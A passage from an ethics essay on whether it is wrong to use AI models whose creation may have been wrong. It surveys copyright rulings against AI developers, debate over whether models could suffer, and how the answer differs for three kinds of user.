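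If an old model has proved harmless, the only strong link left between using it and the wrong of making it is that use may encourage similar wrongs. It is also unclear whom a user who benefits from the model would compensate, since the developer endangered nearly everyone alive, including the user.

### If the wrong was unlicensed training data

Artists and writers often object that developers trained models on their work without permission. Using a finished model may continue that wrong if the model contains copies of the work, but if it contains only what it learned from the work, the copying ended with the training. Courts in London and Munich reached opposite conclusions about whether trained models contain such copies, within a week of each other in November 2025.

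In London, the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty said Stability had used 12 million of its images, according to Castanet's *Stability AI largely wins UK court battle against Getty Images*. Mondaq's *Getty Images vs. Stability AI* explains that Getty dropped its claim about the training because Stability's witnesses testified that all of it had taken place on servers outside the UK. Getty continued with a claim of secondary infringement, which covers people who deal in unlawful copies made by others, such as importers of pirated CDs.

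Getty argued that the model became an infringing copy as soon as Stability made it. Justice Joanna Smith rejected this on 4 November 2025. She accepted that something intangible, such as a file, could be an infringing copy, but only if it contained a copy. According to Mondaq's *Getty fails in the UK courts in its secondary copyright infringement claims*, she held that it wasn't enough that the images were copied while the model was being made. Sookman's *Copyright infringement and AI insights from Stability AI v Getty* (2025) quotes her finding that the final weights "have never contained or stored an infringing copy". How Stability had treated the images during training therefore didn't affect whether the model was an infringing copy.

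A week later, a Munich court ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, a German organisation that collects royalties for musicians. The court found that OpenAI's models had memorised song lyrics, including some by Reinhard Mey and Herbert Grönemeyer, so that simple prompts could reproduce them. "The song lyrics at issue are reproducibly fixed in the models," the court wrote, as translated in Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025). According to the law firm De Bandt, it did not matter that the lyrics took the form of probabilities spread across the weights.

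Both courts could be right about the works in front of them, although their reasoning conflicts and The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright* treats the two rulings as a direct contradiction. De Bandt explains that a model is more likely to memorize a text that appears often in its training data, as popular lyrics do. A photograph that appears once among millions may leave nothing recoverable. One model can therefore contain some works and not others, in which case no single answer about "the weights" covers every work.

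The same Munich court went further on 31 July 2026, in GEMA's case against the American music generator Suno. According to DATEV's *Urteil GEMA gegen SUNO*, the court found infringement in the training in the United States, in the model in Germany and in the songs it produced. Suno had extracted the recordings from YouTube by getting around a technical barrier to downloading. GEMA had prompted Suno with the original lyrics, title and style of six songs, including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young", without describing their melodies or rhythms.

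American courts have focused on how developers get the works they train on. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a class action by authors, a judge held in 2025 that Anthropic could train on lawfully acquired books but could not build a library from pirated ones, as Legal 500's *AI Training And Fair Use After The First Appellate Ruling* (2026) explains. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (20 July 2026) lists the payment as about $3,000 for each of 482,460 works, before costs and fees.

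One author objected and asked the court to order Anthropic to delete its models. The court overruled the objection because such an order went beyond the scope of the settlement. Anthropic must destroy the pirated files but may keep its models, and it says it didn't use those files to train any language model it has sold. The settlement doesn't cover claims about what the models produce, or about anything Anthropic did from 25 August 2025 onward. Claude's customers can't treat the settlement as a training licence from the authors.

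| Case | Collecting the works | The finished model |
|---|---|---|
| *Getty v Stability AI*, London | Not decided, because Getty dropped the claim | Contains no copies |
| *GEMA v OpenAI*, Munich | Lawful, under an exception for text and data mining | Contains copies of the lyrics |
| *Bartz v Anthropic*, San Francisco | Unlawful for a library of pirated books | Lawful to train on books lawfully acquired |

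None of the larger questions is settled. Getty got permission to appeal in December 2025, when a judge said the point had "potentially far-reaching ramifications for AI models" (Tobitt, *Getty vs Stability AI copyright ruling UK*, 2025). The case reached the Court of Appeal in November 2026 (Pinsent Masons, *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*). OpenAI, which argues that models learn statistical patterns and store no copies, has appealed against the Munich ruling (Deutschlandfunk, *ChatGPT-Firma geht gegen Urteil zu Nutzung von Liedtexten*, 2026). The Suno ruling was also open to appeal. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) says that an appeal against the *Bartz* settlement would delay payments to authors until a court had resolved it.

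If the Munich court is right, anyone who downloads an open-weight model that has memorised the lyrics makes a new copy of them, unless an exception such as private copying applies. A customer who uses a closed model through a service copies no weights. The court also held OpenAI responsible for the output, because the company had chosen the training data and the design. An adviser to the European Union's highest court took a similar view of Google's Gemini in November 2026, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*. Copyright owners could try to sue individual users, but Legal 500's *The Gruffalo Goes To Court* (2026) points out that users are numerous and have little money.

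If the London court is right, using the model copies nothing, and the remaining objections are that users benefit from the wrong and encourage more of it. Butt's argument fits the first objection well, because the victims are known and money would help them. The second matters too, because authors could sell training licences if developers had to buy them. In September 2026 a US appeals court counted damage to that potential market when it ruled against ROSS Intelligence, which had trained a legal search tool on a competitor's summaries. That tool returned existing passages instead of writing new text, so the court said it was not deciding the cases about chatbots.

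### If the wrong was creating something that can suffer

A few philosophers worry that developers could create a mind that suffers. Thomas Metzinger argued in *Artificial Suffering* (2021) for a worldwide moratorium until 2050 on research that aims to create artificial consciousness or knowingly risks it. He thinks a system could suffer if it met four conditions:

- it is conscious;
- it has a model of itself;
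- some of its states are bad for it;
- it can't recognise the self-model as a model, and so experiences those states as its own.

Nobody knows whether any current system meets them. A chatbot's claim to be in pain is weak evidence that it is, because it has learned from text by people who feel pain. In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues argued that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will, in the near future, be conscious or matter morally for another reason. They wanted companies to start assessing their models for signs of this.

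Whether it is wrong to use the model depends partly on when it would suffer. If the suffering came only from the corrections a model receives in training, it would end when training ended, and a user would merely benefit from it. If the model suffered whenever it processed text, each use could repeat the wrong, though an unused model would presumably feel nothing, since stored weights compute nothing. In that case, a policy that restricted training but allowed use would limit the creation of new models that suffer while letting people run the existing ones as often as they liked.

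Copying makes the risk of suffering much worse, which is one of Metzinger's worries. A company can run thousands of copies of one set of weights at once, and it is unclear how many minds that would make. There might be one mind for the whole set of weights, one for each running copy, or one for each conversation. If every conversation counted separately and 700 million people held one a week, even a one in 10,000 chance that conversations involve suffering would give an expected 70,000 sufferers a week. If only the weights counted, there would be at most one sufferer per model.

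Stopping use of a model isn't obviously kinder, since a being with moral status might have a life worth living or an interest in continuing to exist. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company lasted, partly out of concern for their possible welfare. It had already let some Claude models end persistently abusive conversations. Such measures address the conditions of use, so they would not be enough if a model suffers in ordinary conversations too.

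### Three users

The links apply differently to different users. Suppose three people think it was wrong to make the models they use. A translator runs an open-weight model from a company that has gone out of business, a programmer runs one from an active laboratory, such as Moonshot's Kimi K3, and a lawyer pays $20 a month for a closed model.

| Link to the wrong | Translator, defunct maker | Programmer, active laboratory | Lawyer, paid service |
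|---|---|---|---|
| Encourages more making | Hardly at all | A little, by adding to the model's popularity | Yes, through money and perhaps data |
| Expresses approval | Not if the use is private | Slightly, if the use is public | Perhaps, but a customer can also protest |
| Takes a benefit | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Copies protected works, if weights contain them | Yes, by downloading | Yes, by downloading | No, the company holds the weights |
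| Repeats suffering, if running the model causes it | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The translator has the strongest case for using the model if the wrong in making it was a gamble. The translator's use gives no company money or data, and no company remains that could train a successor. The use could still encourage others slightly if it showed that people welcome models whatever their origin. If the model is safe to run, the argument against using it fails for the translator on every view about complicity described above.

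The programmer pays nothing either, but Moonshot may gain from the model's popularity. Someone who wanted to avoid helping the company could use the model privately and publish no improvements, though other users would then go without them. Running an open-weight model may also take a little revenue from companies that sell closed ones, which an opponent of all frontier training could count as a reason to use one.

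The lawyer's payments are harder to defend while training continues. But the lawyer could switch to an older or smaller open-weight model, and would lose little if the work doesn't need the best available model. If the work saves lives, as a hospital's might, the benefit could outweigh a small expected contribution to the next training run. The lawyer could also donate to groups that campaign for limits on AI. A donation wouldn't exactly offset the lawyer's contribution to training, but on Kagan's expected-value reasoning it could easily have more effect than cancelling a subscription.

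The order changes if the wrong was copying or suffering. The translator and the programmer, unlike the lawyer, make new copies of any lyrics in the weights. For suffering, what matters is running the model, whether or not the maker is defunct or the model was free. The lawyer's use might even be less objectionable if the company looked for signs of distress and acted on them, since nobody checks what a private user does with downloaded weights.

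### The case for using the models

Many people reject the first premise because they think existing models have done far more good than harm, that the risk of disaster was small when developers trained them, or that learning from published work is fair. The judge in the *Bartz* case agreed with the last view for lawfully acquired books. In July 2026 the Delhi High Court made a similar provisional finding in a case against OpenAI, though it also held that Indian law applied to training done abroad. Mint's *OpenAI Challenges Delhi High Court Ruling On India’s Copyright Law* (2026) reports that OpenAI has appealed against the second point.

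A supporter of a use-only policy can also reject the premise that it was wrong to make the existing models, and still oppose further training. They can consistently think that developers acted acceptably when they made the models of 2026, but that making much more capable ones would be wrong because the danger grows with ability. On that view, the cutoff date separates acceptable models from unacceptable ones, and people who use the permitted models are not at fault for using them. The moral argument is a problem mainly for people who think the existing models should never have been made.

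They also reply that the model already exists, and refusing to run it won't undo the training. A doctor who declined to use a helpful model because of its origins would leave patients worse off without helping anyone its makers had wronged. This argument is persuasive in the translator's case. It is weaker in the lawyer's, because refusing would deny money to a company that is still active, and it fails if running the model causes suffering.

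Refusing to use a wrongly made model can also help people who haven't been wronged yet. American courts exclude some evidence that the police obtained illegally, even when it would convict a guilty person, because police who can't use such evidence have less reason to break the law. The US Federal Trade Commission has applied similar reasoning to AI. In 2021 it required Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app, to delete customers' photos as well as the facial recognition models it had developed with them without proper consent.

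If governments promised to delete any model trained in breach of the limit, nobody could profit by breaking it. They could exempt models trained before the cutoff, since their makers broke no such rule. But deletion works only while the developer holds every copy. The FTC's order that Everalbum delete its models would have achieved much less if the company had published their weights.
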